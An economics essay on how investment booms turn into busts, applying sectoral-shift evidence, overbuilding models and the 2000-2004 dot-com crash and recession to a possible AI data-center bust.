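Austrian economists replied quickly. Roger Garrison argued in *Paul Krugman on the Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle* that Krugman's criticism was too broad, because Milton Friedman, Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas all had theories in which an artificial boom leads to a bust. The Mises Review's *"The Hangover Theory," by Paul Krugman* (1999) said he had misunderstood the Austrian theory of how booms start. In that theory, an expansion of bank credit pushes the interest rate below its natural level, which depends on how strongly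 people prefer having goods now to later. Garrison and Callahan (2002), in *A Classic Hayekian Hangover*, accepted the hangover metaphor and compared the interest rate to a minimum drinking age. These replies are mostly about why booms begin, but Krugman had asked why good workers should be idle after they end.

A better answer to him is that workers have less information about where to go in a bust than in a boom. In a boom, an employer who needs electricians offers higher pay, and they move straight from one job to another. In a bust, their employer lays them off before anyone knows who else needs them, and they are unemployed until they find out. This answers the first objection but not the second, that nearly all industries shrink together.

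### Evidence on sectoral shifts

In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment* (1982), David Lilien tried to measure how much unemployment comes from the movement of workers between industries. For each year he calculated how widely employment growth varied across American industries. If half of all workers are in industries growing by 6 percent and half are in industries shrinking by 2 percent, average growth is 2 percent and each industry is 4 percentage points from the average, so his measure is 4. If every industry grows by 2 percent, the measure is zero. Unemployment tended to be high when the measure was high, and Lilien concluded that shifts between industries had caused most of the swings in unemployment in the 1970s.

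In *Cyclical Unemployment: Sectoral Shifts or Aggregate Disturbances?* (1986), Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz pointed out a flaw in using the dispersion of employment growth across industries to measure how much labour is moving between them. Dispersion can rise in a recession even when no one changes industry. If hospital employment grows by 3 percent every year, while steel employment rises by 5 percent in good years and falls by 5 percent in bad ones, the gap between their growth rates widens from 2 points in a good year to 8 points in a bad one, even if no steelworker moves to a hospital.

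Abraham and Katz proposed job vacancies as a test. If workers are mainly moving from one industry to another, the growing industries should advertise more jobs while unemployment rises. If demand is short everywhere, job advertising should fall. They found that help-wanted advertising fell when employment growth became more uneven across industries, so weak demand looks like the main cause. The same test would be useful after an AI bust, because monthly vacancy figures would show whether other employers were looking for people.

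### A two-sector example

A hypothetical economy can produce $1,000 billion of goods and services a year. It spends $100 billion on data centers, $200 billion on all other investment and $700 billion on household consumption. The interest rate is 5 percent. Data center spending then drops to $40 billion, which leaves a gap of $60 billion between total spending and what the economy can produce.

In this made-up example, each one-point cut in the interest rate adds $15 billion to other investment and $5 billion to household spending, and households reduce their spending by a third of any income they lose. The result depends on how far the rate falls.

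| Spending ($ billion) | Before | Rate falls 3 points | Rate falls 1 point | Rate stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Other investment | 200 | 245 | 215 | 200 |
| Households | 700 | 715 | 685 | 670 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **940** | **910** |

Cutting the interest rate by three percentage points adds exactly $60 billion to other spending. Workers who had built data centers now build homes and factories, and output does not change. The lower rate has brought about the reallocation that the liquidationists wanted.

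If the interest rate does not move, data center builders lose $60 billion of income and spend $20 billion less in shops. Shop workers and their suppliers lose that $20 billion and cut their own spending by about $7 billion, and so on. In total, income falls by $90 billion, 1.5 times the original loss. Consumption falls even though nothing was wrong with the shops, which answers Krugman's question about why other industries shrink.

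Falling inflation makes this worse by raising the real rate. If expected inflation drops by one point while the stated rate stays at 5 percent, other spending falls by another $20 billion before any further rounds, and output drops to $880 billion. The result also depends on how strongly borrowers respond. If each one-point cut added only $10 billion to other spending, the central bank would need to cut by six points, but it can cut only five before the rate reaches zero.

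### Overbuilding when interest rates cannot fall far enough

Rognlie, Shleifer and Simsek (2018), in *Investment Hangover and the Great Recession*, worked out this mechanism in full. They had the American housing bust in mind, but their model applies to any long-lived capital, including railroads.

In the model, the economy wakes up with more of one kind of capital than it wants. Say it wants 100 units of housing and has 110. Over the next several years a fifth of the stock wears out, which leaves 88, so builders add 12 units. Had there been no excess, they would have added 20 to replace what wore out. The general formula for construction is

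i = [δ − b(1 − δ)] × h

where h is the amount of capital the economy wants, b is the excess as a share of h, and δ is the share that wears out. Here δ is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so i is 12.

Builders are therefore spending 8 units less than usual. The central bank lowers the interest rate, and other investment and consumption expand. But the stated rate cannot fall much below zero, and because prices are slow to change in the model, the real rate cannot fall much further either. At that floor, only so many projects are worth doing, so there is a limit to how much other spending can grow. Call this limit R. The economy avoids a recession only if

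b ≤ R / [(1 − δ) × h]

If R is 4 units, the threshold is 4/80, or 5 percent. An economy that has overbuilt by 3 percent reallocates its workers and avoids a recession, which fits Hayek's account. One that has overbuilt by 10 percent loses 8 units of construction, gains at most 4 units of other spending, and falls into recession from the shortage of demand that Keynes described.

When Rognlie and colleagues modelled an adjustment spread over several years, a large overhang produced a two-phase slump. At first, all kinds of investment fall. Companies outside the overbuilt industry can borrow cheaply, but they expect weak sales and do not want new machines. Later, as they begin to expect a recovery, cheap credit leads them to invest again, while the overbuilt industry stays depressed. American data after 2008 fit this pattern. By 2015, business investment had almost regained its earlier share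 of output and car sales had rebounded, but home building was still low. If household debt had been the whole explanation, car sales should have lagged too.

This also complicates Abraham and Katz's evidence. If overbuilding in one industry can set off a general shortage of demand, a fall in vacancies everywhere does not rule out a sectoral cause.

The estimated harm depends on whether the interest rate can fall. Rognlie and colleagues used an outside estimate that the United States had about 3.4 million surplus homes in 2007, worth around $480 billion, or 4 percent of output as they measured it. In their model, this surplus alone lowered the interest rate by only 0.2 points and caused no recession. They then ran the model with the interest rate already at zero because the return investors demanded for taking risk had jumped. The same surplus now reduced output by about 2 percent over the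 first two years, and the total loss came to about 5.3 percent of a year's output. As a rough check, multiplying the shortfall in home building, about 3.5 percent of a year's output, by the model's multiplier of 1.5 gives nearly the same total.

These figures do not carry over directly to AI. The model has a single interest rate for housing and business capital, and it produces a steeper fall in house prices and a quicker recovery in business investment than actually occurred. It also lets workers change industries without delay, so it probably understates the cost of reallocation when the central bank has room to cut interest rates.

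In the model, a given excess of capital is also more likely to cause a recession if the capital lasts longer, because it reduces the need for new construction for years. Surplus chips would wear out or become outdated sooner than surplus buildings and power lines.

The problem can arise even when interest rates are above zero. Under a gold standard or a fixed exchange rate, a central bank may be unable to cut enough even from 4 or 5 percent. Rognlie and colleagues cite the American railroad boom that began in 1879. Construction rose from 2,665 miles in 1878 to 11,569 in 1882, then fell, hurting iron and steel makers. The economy began to revive in 1885, when railroad building was at its lowest. Other industries eventually took over, after a slump of about two years.

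They find that in a severe slump a government should encourage investment even in the overbuilt industry, which Schumpeter would have rejected. A surplus house is of little use today, but it saves someone from having to build one later, and the workers who build it would otherwise have been idle. They would restrain investment before a bust, preferably through taxes or limits on financing rather than higher interest rates, which would also hurt the rest of the economy.

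### How fear of unemployment can deepen a slump

*Reconciling Hayek's and Keynes' views of recessions* (Beaudry, Galizia and Portier, 2014) presents a model in which prices and wages adjust freely, but the economy can still end up with too little spending, in a slump that feeds on itself. The model's two imperfections are that workers and employers take time to find each other and that workers cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs.

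1. Households already own plenty of houses, cars and appliances, so they buy fewer new ones. This much is efficient, as Hayek would have said.
2. Companies expect lower sales and look for fewer workers.
3. The chance of being without a job rises.
4. Households save more in case it happens to them, and buy less again.
5. Companies hire even fewer people.

Steps three and four are linked because an extra dollar is worth more to someone without a job than to someone with one. Suppose it is worth 1 to an employed person and 2 to an unemployed one. If the risk of unemployment is 5 percent, the expected value of keeping the dollar is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. If the risk rises to 10 percent, it is 1.10. A purchase that was just worth making at the lower risk is no longer worth it. Each household is prudent to spend less, but doing so makes other people's jobs less secure, which no household takes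 into account.

A strange consequence is that inheriting more houses and cars can make everyone worse off. Beaudry and colleagues stress that this holds only when the economy already has about as much capital as it needs. Destroying all of its capital would always make people poorer.

Beaudry and colleagues also looked at nine American recessions, from 1957 to 2007. For each, they added up the previous ten years of investment, compared it with productivity and removed the long-run trend. Deeper recessions followed heavier investment, with a correlation of 0.77 for business capital, 0.81 for housing and 0.89 for consumer durables. The correlation with the length of the recovery was weaker, especially for business capital, at 0.55. They call this suggestive at best. Nine recessions are very few, and investment was often heavy in all three categories at once, as it might be if easy credit had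 caused both the boom and the crash.

In a conference discussion, Werning (2014) remarked that the paper takes its description of recessions from Hayek and its prescription from Keynes. That prescription, government spending, breaks the cycle of fear but also prolongs the surplus of goods, which postpones the recovery. Beaudry and colleagues find that some stimulus can be worth this delay.

In Rognlie and colleagues' model, a central bank with plenty of room to cut interest rates can prevent the recession by cutting far enough. Beaudry and colleagues suspect that monetary policy would be of limited help, because slow-moving prices do not cause the downturn in their model. If they are right, a high interest rate at the end of a boom offers less protection than the two-sector example implies, and unemployment benefits matter more.

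### Crowding out and its reversal

Crowding out is the same process in the opposite direction. If the example economy is fully employed and data center spending rises from $40 billion to $100 billion, the extra workers and materials have to come from other uses. Builders bid up wages and the price of electrical equipment, and the central bank raises the interest rate by three points to stop prices from rising. Other investment falls from $245 billion to $200 billion. When the boom ends, the central bank can lower the rate again, and the homes and factories that people postponed become affordable.

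But a bust can reverse only as much crowding out as the boom caused. If the economy had $60 billion of idle capacity when the boom began, the data centers would have employed people who had no other work, and no other industry would need them afterwards. So if Hetrick is right that AI has starved the rest of the economy, other industries are more likely to hire the workers who lose their jobs in a bust.

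The railroad bust of the 1870s shows that the reversal can be slow. De Long estimates that railroad construction employed about a tenth of the country's paid non-farm workers in the early 1870s and less than 3 percent in 1875. Interest rates on railroad bonds fell steeply, as expected when a large borrower withdraws, but the industrial recession still lasted two years.

Even when other employers want to expand, the freed resources may not suit them. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s. Several years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less, partly because their skills were worth less to a new employer. Workers may also live in the wrong place. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) found that when an American state loses jobs,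 its unemployment rate returns to normal after some five to seven years, mostly because people move away rather than because new employers arrive.

Equipment can be harder to move than people. Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro's *Displaced Capital* (2001) traced machinery from aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. It reported that the machinery sold for far less than replacement cost, even after allowing for age, that the most specialized machines lost the most value, and that selling everything took years. Chips designed to train AI models likewise have few buyers outside AI.

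Reallocation therefore goes best when interest rates can fall a long way and lenders are healthy enough to pass the cuts on. Other industries must also respond to cheaper credit, as home builders did after 2001, though housing was weak in 2026. If other industries don't respond, public spending can fill part of the gap. A gradual decline also helps. If data center construction shrank over five years, retirements and ordinary job changes would absorb much of the decline, but a sudden stop would put those workers out of work all at once, before it was clear where else they were needed.

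## 2000 to 2002: how the dot-com crash spread through the stock market

In the late 1990s American investors paid very high prices for shares in internet companies, software firms, chip makers and telephone networks. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange where many of these shares traded, rose about sevenfold between 1995 and March 10, 2000, when it peaked at 5,049. By October 9, 2002 it had fallen 78 percent, to 1,114. For the first year the crash looked like a textbook sector rotation because most shares outside technology rose, but then almost all shares fell.

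### March 2000 to spring 2001: technology falls and most other shares rise

The S&P 500 peaked two weeks after the Nasdaq, at 1,527 on March 24, 2000. In September it came within 1 percent of that record, while the Nasdaq was still roughly a sixth below its peak. Forsyth's *A Tech Bust Gave Way to a Broader Rally* quotes figures from Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank for late March to the end of the year. Technology shares lost 52 percent and communications shares 39 percent, while utilities, health care companies and makers of consumer staples such as food and soap gained 40 to 45 percent.

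The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value. An equal-weighted version gives the smallest member as much influence as Microsoft. From the technology peak to the end of 2000, the usual index fell 13 percent, while the equal-weighted one rose about 10 percent. Investors could not follow that comparison at the time, because S&P launched the equal-weighted index only in 2003 and calculated the earlier figures afterwards (Edwards, Ganti and Preston, *Worth the Weight*, 2024).

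Technology and telecommunications made up about 40 percent of the American market by value in 2000, according to MSCI's *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?* (2025). If a sector with a share w of the index falls by d, the other sectors have to rise by

g = w × d / (1 − w)

to keep the index level. With w at 0.4, a 30 percent fall in technology requires a 20 percent gain everywhere else, and an 80 percent fall requires a gain of 53 percent.

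In the table below, the yearly returns include dividends and come from S&P Dow Jones Indices. The changes from the index's peak to its low exclude dividends and come from Fortune Financial Advisors' *Comparing Sector Performance During the Last Two Bear Markets*. The last column gives the first year-end at which a sector was back above its highest year-end value of 1999 to 2001, based on compounding the yearly returns.

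| Sector | 2000 (%) | 2001 (%) | 2002 (%) | March 24, 2000 to October 9, 2002 (%) | Recovered by end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | +57 | −30 | −30 | −48 | 2006 |
| Health care | +37 | −12 | −19 | −7 | 2007 |
| Financials | +26 | −9 | −15 | −25 | 2003 |
| Consumer staples | +17 | −6 | −4 | +24 | 2004 |
| Energy | +16 | −10 | −11 | −18 | 2003 |
| Industrials | +6 | −6 | −26 | −38 | 2004 |
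| Materials | −16 | +3 | −5 | −25 | 2003 |
| Consumer discretionary | −20 | +3 | −24 | −41 | 2006 |
| Telecommunications | −39 | −12 | −34 | −74 | 2016 |
| Information technology | −41 | −26 | −37 | −82 | 2015 |
| **S&P 500** | **−9** | **−12** | **−22** | **−49** | **2006** |

Investors also moved from growth shares, which are expensive because buyers expect profits to rise quickly, to value shares, which are cheap relative to current profits or assets. In 2000, choosing value shares protected investors much better than choosing small companies did. The investment consultant Callan (2009) reports that small American value companies gained 23 percent that year, while small growth companies lost 22 percent and small companies as a whole lost 3 percent. Among large companies, value gained 6 percent and growth lost 22 percent.

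Daily prices show the same split. Buccheri, Marmi and Mantegna (2013), in *Evolution of correlation structure of industrial indices of US equity markets*, studied 49 American industries. When industries rise and fall together, a single common factor accounts for most of their movement. That factor accounted for about 70 percent in the crisis of 2008 and 2009 but only 31 percent in the dot-com period, when a second factor separated computers, software, chips and measuring equipment from nearly everything else. *Canonical Sectors and Evolution of Firms in the US Stock Markets* (2015), which sorted shares into eight groups by how their prices moved, also describes the dot-com bubble as confined to technology.

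That description fits only the first year of the crash. The separation that Buccheri and colleagues found began in March 1999, during the boom, and ended in April 2001. Most other sectors had their worst losses after that.

### Spring 2001 to October 2002: nearly everything falls

Counting dividends, the equal-weighted index did not peak until late May 2001, fourteen months after the S&P 500. It then lost 39 percent by October 9, 2002, according to PortfoliosLab's *S&P 500 Equal Weighted TR Index (^SPXEWTR)*. Shares in the typical large American company thus went through a bear market (a fall of at least 20 percent) that began after technology shares had already lost more than half their value.

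Only two of the ten sectors rose in 2001, materials and consumer discretionary (which includes carmakers and retailers), and both had fallen in 2000. In 2002 every sector fell, for the first time since S&P began keeping such records in 1981, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Financial Markets Rocked Again In '02*.

Technology and telecommunications still accounted for most of the S&P 500's 49 percent fall between March 2000 and October 2002. They made up 40 percent of the index by weight and lost about 80 percent of their value, which explains roughly 32 percentage points of the fall. The remaining 17 points imply that the other sectors lost a little over a quarter of their value on average. These estimates are rough because S&P changed the membership of the index during the period.

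Utilities went from the best-performing sector in 2000 to the worst in 2001. Despite their reputation for safety, many had borrowed heavily after deregulation to trade power and build plants for the open market. Investors who bought utilities to escape the dot-com boom were therefore exposed to another boom in the power business. Shares of Enron, the most famous energy trader, nearly doubled during 2000, but the company went bankrupt in December 2001, after which lenders became wary of similar companies.

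### Why the selling spread

The United States was in recession from March to November 2001, around the time of the first broad losses. But the S&P 500 had its worst year of the three in 2002, when the economy was growing again. Share prices usually turn up before a recession ends, but this time they reached their final low eleven months after it ended.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 closed the New York Stock Exchange until the following Monday, and prices dropped sharply when it reopened. The S&P 500 fell 8.2 percent in September, less than the 9.2 percent it had lost in February, according to monthly figures from StatMuse. It gained 1.8 percent in October and 7.5 percent in November, just enough to make up the September loss. PLANSPONSOR's *Value Outperforms Growth in Q1 2002* reported that small value shares were 37 percent above their September low by the end of March 2002. The attacks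 badly hurt airlines and insurers, but they cannot explain why the market was much lower a year later.

The accounting scandals are a better explanation for the market's fall in the summer of 2002. On June 25 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investment, which made its profits look larger. The S&P 500 fell 18 percent over the next four weeks, as investors wondered which other companies' accounts were false. But the index had already fallen by about a sixth between March and WorldCom's admission, and Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 had not stopped the recovery from that September's low.

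The reported earnings of S&P 500 companies also fell, by roughly half in 2001, partly because companies wrote off the cost of acquisitions they had made at the top of the boom. But a share's price depends on many years of future profits, so one bad year should not halve it unless investors expect the damage to last.

Campbell, Giglio and Polk (2010), in *Hard Times*, tried to measure how far those expectations changed. (This is John Campbell of Harvard, not the Campbell who studied railway shares.) They start from an accounting relationship:

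unexpected return = news about future profits − news about future discount rates

"Hard Times", a 2013 paper by John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Christopher Polk, attributes the fall of 2000 to 2002 mainly to higher discount rates, whereas in 2007 to 2009 investors expected permanently lower profits. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for holding shares. If they require more, prices must fall until the same profits provide it. The paper estimates the discount-rate part of each fall from variables that have predicted returns in the past and treats the rest as the profit part. A different choice of variables could change the split, although several alternatives gave similar results.

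A rise in discount rates helps explain why growth shares fell hardest. At a rate of 5 percent, a payment of $100 due in one year is worth $95.24 today, and one due in twenty years is worth $37.69. If the rate rises to 8 percent, the first payment loses about 3 percent of its value and the second loses 43 percent. In 2000, most of an internet company's expected profits were many years away, while a soap maker was already earning profits.

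A rotation into value shares may fail when a downturn reflects lower expected profits. Campbell and colleagues argue that value shares do worse than growth shares in such downturns because the losses are permanent. In the data since 1929, they attribute only three downturns mainly to lower expected profits, which are the start of the Great Depression, the recession of 1937 and 1938, and the downturn of 2007 to 2009. Between October 2007 and March 2009 the S&P 500 lost 57 percent, not much more than in the dot-com crash, but every sector fell by at least 31 percent and financials lost 83 percent. The argument also fits the radio bust, in which railroad shares did not protect investors.

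None of the four causes explains the fall on its own, and the September attacks mattered least. In March 2000 the market traded at a very expensive 31 times profits, so prices had a long way to fall once investors became less willing to take risks. The recession and the scandals gave them reasons for caution and plausibly account for much of the timing.

### How long recovery took

The Nasdaq did not pass its March 2000 peak until April 2015. The S&P 500 passed its own peak in May 2007 but fell below it again in the financial crisis. With dividends included, the equal-weighted index had returned to its May 2001 peak by December 2003.

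A large fund that tracks the technology sector fell 82 percent from its peak and needed another 3,619 trading sessions to recover, PortfoliosLab calculates. It recovered in early 2017, later than the date in the table, because the sector peaked in March 2000, well above its value at the end of 1999. Individual companies generally did worse. Of the technology firms that lost half their value between 2000 and 2003, fewer than one in five ever passed their old highs, according to MSCI's *Seven Lean Years and Other Lessons from the Last Tech-Stock Correction*. Those that did took seven years on average.

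Outside technology and telecommunications, health care was the slowest sector to recover, and utilities were also slow. These two sectors had gained the most in 2000. Materials, which lost 16 percent that year, recovered by the end of 2003. Investors leaving technology had pushed up the prices of sectors that seemed safe, and people who bought late lost money.

### What an investor who rotated in March 2000 earned

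The table below tracks a $10,000 investment from the S&P 500's peak on March 24, 2000 to the index's low on October 9, 2002. It leaves out dividends, taxes and trading costs.

| What the investor held | Value on October 9, 2002 |
|---|---|
| Technology | $1,760 |
| The S&P 500 | $5,090 |
| The eight sectors outside technology and telecommunications, in equal amounts | $7,770 |
| Utilities, health care and consumer staples, in equal amounts | $8,990 |
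| Consumer staples only | $12,420 |

Moving from technology into other sectors was far better than staying put, but most such moves still lost money. An investor who chose the three defensive sectors had about $14,000 at the end of 2000, on Reid's figures, but lost more than a third of it over the next 21 months. To keep the gain, that investor also had to move out of shares.

Small value shares did better. By Callan's count, they returned 14 percent in 2001 and lost 11 percent in 2002, which left them up 24 percent over the three calendar years from 2000 to 2002. A broad index of American bonds returned more, about 33 percent. Fortune (2020) calculates that value shares gained 62 percent between the start of the bear market and the autumn of 2004, when the S&P 500 was still down about 20 percent.

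Few people earned those returns. Funds that specialized in small value companies gained 2 percent a year in the three years to March 2003, or about 6 percent in total, while the average American stock fund lost 13.1 percent a year, or about 34 percent in total (ThinkAdvisor, 2003). S&P found that only 46 percent of actively managed large-company funds and 28 percent of small-company funds beat their indexes from 2000 to 2002 (ThinkAdvisor, January 2003).

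Investors as a group could not have rotated from some stocks into others, because every seller needs a buyer. Asness made this point in InvestmentNews' *Lost decade?*, saying that investors "add up to cap-weighted, not equal-weighted indexes." At the time, the equal-weighted index was 66 percent above its March 2000 level and the S&P 500 was 19 percent below its own.

### Why the first year was a poor guide

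At the end of 2000, there was reasonable evidence that the market was going through a harmless rotation. Utilities and staples, the usual refuges from a recession, had risen, but so had industrial companies, and financial companies had gained 26 percent. Materials and consumer discretionary shares had fallen, which was evidence against a harmless rotation. The recession began within three months, so even the rise in industrial shares was misleading.

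In July 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Will Longtime Wallflowers Keep New Star Status?* listed worries about rising interest rates, expensive oil and the end of easy money for internet companies as reasons why neglected shares had taken the lead. But the economy was still strong enough for investors to think the rest of the market would hold up. Nobody in 2000 could have allowed for the September 11 attacks or WorldCom's false accounts.

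The rotation was also hard to see while it was happening. Ganti (2020) points out in *標普 500等權重指數驚現不尋常表現，但並非史無前例* that the equal-weighted S&P 500 was still 5.9 percent behind the standard index over the twelve months to August 2000, because that period included the last months of the boom. Within another two months, the equal-weighted index had moved ahead. By the time a full year of returns made the pattern clear, the rise in other shares was nearly over.

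When software shares slumped in early 2026, Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank drew a lesson from 2000. He said in Pringle (2026), *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?*, that a market can absorb a long rotation for some time, but that it becomes harder for the index to hold up as losses in a dominant sector deepen. This is true arithmetically, because the further technology shares fall, the more other sectors have to gain to offset them. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why the other sectors later fell too, and one episode isn't enough to establish how often that happens.

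An investor who saw a rotation in late 2000 and judged other shares safe would have lost money when the fall in share prices broadened. That broader fall was a poor guide to the economy. Anyone who expected a depression in October 2002, when the S&P 500 was down 49 percent, would have been wrong, because the recession had been mild and had ended almost a year before.

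## 2001 to 2004: the mild recession, the Federal Reserve and the fear of deflation

The American recession that followed the dot-com boom lasted eight months, from March to November 2001, compared with an average of eleven for earlier postwar recessions. Output was never more than about half a percent below its peak in the revised national accounts. Household spending grew in every quarter, but business investment and employment did much worse.

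The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* reported that payroll employment was 2.7 million lower in September 2003 than in February 2001, although the recession had been over for almost two years. Unemployment rose from 4.3 percent at the start of the recession to 5.5 percent at its end. It reached a nine-year high of 6.4 percent in June 2003, according to The Vindicator's *Group pinpoints end of recession*. Payrolls did not regain their peak until early 2005.

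Jobs disappeared while output grew because each worker was producing more. Roughly,

growth in employment = growth in output − growth in output per worker

*Monetary Policy and the Housing Bubble* (Bernanke, 2010) puts output growth at just above 2 percent a year in 2002 and the first half of 2003. If output per worker rises by 3 percent in such a year, employers need about 1 percent fewer people. Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, noted that many economists blamed the slow growth on an investment overhang. On this view, equipment bought during the boom also kept raising productivity, so companies could meet modest sales growth without hiring.

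### The fall in technology and telecom investment

American businesses spent $402 billion on software, computers and communications equipment in 2000, about 4 percent of the country's output. The table shows how that spending changed from the end of one year to the end of the next, based on figures from Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*.

| Change in business spending (%) | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
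|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +12.2 | −9.6 | +2.5 | +10.6 |
| Computers | +9.2 | −23.4 | +8.4 | +25.4 |
| Communications equipment | +28.6 | −21.1 | −9.8 | +15.2 |
| All other equipment | +0.2 | −7.8 | +0.3 | +3.6 |

Technology investment had been adding about 0.75 percentage points a year to economic growth, but in 2001 it subtracted 0.4 points. That swing accounts for over a third of the slowdown in growth between 2000 and 2001. Companies also bought less of other equipment in 2001.

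Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, doubts that businesses overall had bought far too much technology. He compared actual investment with a Federal Reserve model's predictions, which were based on the falling price of equipment and other economic conditions. The model explained most of the boom up to 1998. In 1999 it predicted growth of 14.7 percent, but investment grew 20.5 percent. In 2001 it predicted growth of 7.9 percent, but investment fell 7.8 percent, according to the data then available. Doms found the clearest overspending among dot-com companies and telephone networks.

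The telecom bust hit equipment suppliers hard. In *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*, Gabriel (2002), an FDIC economist, reported that monthly orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001. Equipment factories went from using 87 percent of their capacity to about 55 percent, and they cut one job in five during 2001.

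Only 2 to 5 percent of the fiber-optic cable in the United States was carrying traffic. Gabriel pointed out that putting cable in the ground was only about 5 percent of the cost of bringing it into service. Most of the money went on the electronics at each end, so a company already digging a trench could sensibly bury far more cable than it needed. He thought a shortage of working capacity might follow, because companies had almost stopped connecting new lines. But falling prices suggest that there was also too much working capacity at the time. Noam (2006) reports that network companies halved their capital spending and that the industry stabilized only in 2004.

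### Who held the telecom debt

Telecom companies worldwide borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001, according to Greenspan (2002) in *International Financial Risk Management*. High share prices had reassured lenders, because a company in trouble could supposedly sell new shares to repay its loans. Lenders lost that protection when share prices collapsed. By Gabriel's figures, telecom companies accounted for about 13 percent of the value of corporate bond defaults in 2000 and 26 percent in 2001, more than any other industry.

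The largest failure was WorldCom, which filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of reported assets. It had about $30 billion of bonds outstanding but only $2.65 billion of debt on its main bank credit line, according to GlobalCapital's *Worldcom Bids Nosedive; Investors Sit Tight*. After the company admitted that its accounts were false, buyers offered less than 20 cents on the dollar for the bank debt and about five cents less for the bonds. Bondholders therefore stood to lose roughly ten times as much as the banks.

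WorldCom had many bondholders. Traders quoted in GlobalCapital's *Worldcom Bondholders Gear Up For Recovery Battle* believed that no single firm owned as much as $1 billion of its debt. ThinkAdvisor (2002) listed the five life insurance groups with the largest known holdings, which totaled about $1.6 billion. American International Group (AIG) held the most, at $415 million. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are funds that buy bonds or loans and sell investors claims of varying risk on the income, also held some of the debt. GlobalCapital's *WorldCom Woes Wreak Havoc On Cash Flow CDOs* reported that 84 of about 500 CDOs rated by Standard & Poor's held WorldCom debt, whereas only 16 had been exposed to Enron.

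A loss does less harm to the economy if the lender cannot suffer a run. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If $8 of the loans go bad, the capital is gone and depositors have good reason to withdraw their money. A pension fund that loses $8 on $100 of bonds also has a shortfall, but it owes its pensions over decades, so nobody can demand the money immediately.

Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought this spreading of losses was a large part of why no major American financial institution had defaulted. He also thought banks had more capital and managed their lending better than in earlier decades. The record for those years supports him. Eleven insured American banks failed in 2002, none of them large.

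He was too confident about the future, although he warned that the new market in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had not yet been tested by a widespread credit downturn. In 2008 AIG needed a government rescue after selling that kind of protection on mortgage securities. Telecom losses had been spread widely among investors who could bear them, but many mortgage losses fell on banks and other firms that relied on short-term borrowing.

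### Interest-rate cuts and tax cuts

The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates on January 3, 2001, two months before the recession began and almost eleven months before the NBER announced it.

| Date | Policy rate (%) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2001 | 6.00 | First cut, from 6.5 percent, between scheduled meetings |
| June 7, 2001 | 4.00 | First tax cut becomes law |
| June 27, 2001 | 3.75 | Sixth cut |
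| September 17, 2001 | 3.00 | Eighth cut, on the day the stock exchange reopens |
| December 11, 2001 | 1.75 | Eleventh cut |
| March 9, 2002 | 1.75 | Law extends unemployment benefits and gives tax relief for new equipment |
| November 6, 2002 | 1.25 | First cut in eleven months |
| May 28, 2003 | 1.25 | Second tax cut becomes law |
| June 25, 2003 | 1.00 | Last cut |
| June 30, 2004 | 1.25 | First increase |

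The first tax cut helped in the slump largely by luck, because George W. Bush had proposed it during his election campaign, when the economy was booming. Congress expected it to cost $1.35 trillion over ten years, but most of the cuts in tax rates were to come later. The immediate part was about $38 billion in rebate checks, up to $300 for a single person and $600 for a couple, which the Treasury mailed between July and September 2001.

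The Treasury mailed the rebate checks in an order set by the last digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. So in *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* (2006), David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles could compare families who had received a check with similar families still waiting for one. They estimated that households spent about two-thirds of the money within six months, which would have added around $25 billion of spending, or about half a percent of output over those months.

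Later fiscal help took longer to arrive. On November 26, 2001, the day the NBER announced the recession, Bush asked Congress for a stimulus bill he could sign before Christmas (CNN/Money, 2001). He signed one in March 2002, four months after the recession had ended. The 2003 law brought forward income-tax cuts planned for later years, sent parents further checks, and reduced taxes on dividends and capital gains. Hiring was still weak in 2003, so this help was more timely than its date suggests.

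The federal budget went from a surplus of $236 billion in fiscal 2000 to a deficit of $378 billion in fiscal 2003. The tax cuts caused only part of this swing, as revenue from taxes on share gains also collapsed and military spending rose after the September 11 attacks.

### How close the United States came to deflation

Consumer prices rose by only 1.1 percent in the year to June 2002. This was disinflation, as the price level never began a sustained fall. The Federal Reserve was worried because the first figures for 2003 showed that inflation in its preferred index, which tracks the prices households pay excluding food and energy, had slowed to about 1 percent and seemed to be falling steeply. Another recession might have pushed it below zero. Later revisions raised the figure, so the danger was smaller than it had looked, as Bernanke acknowledged in 2010.

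Japan, where prices were already falling, was an example of what people feared. CNN/Money (2002) reported in July 2002 that a Federal Reserve paper on Japan had led bond traders to compare the United States with Japan. Japan's deflation was slow, but its economy had grown by an average of only about 1 percent a year over the previous decade, according to *Will the U.S. Economy Catch the Japanese Disease?* (Stockman, 2002).

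Bernanke tried to calm these fears in a speech on November 21, 2002. He called the chance of significant deflation "extremely small", partly because American banks were healthy and partly because the public still expected prices to rise. The median respondent in a University of Michigan survey expected inflation of 2.9 percent a year over the following five to ten years. His main argument was that a government that issues paper money can always create more of it, and that enough new money will eventually raise prices.

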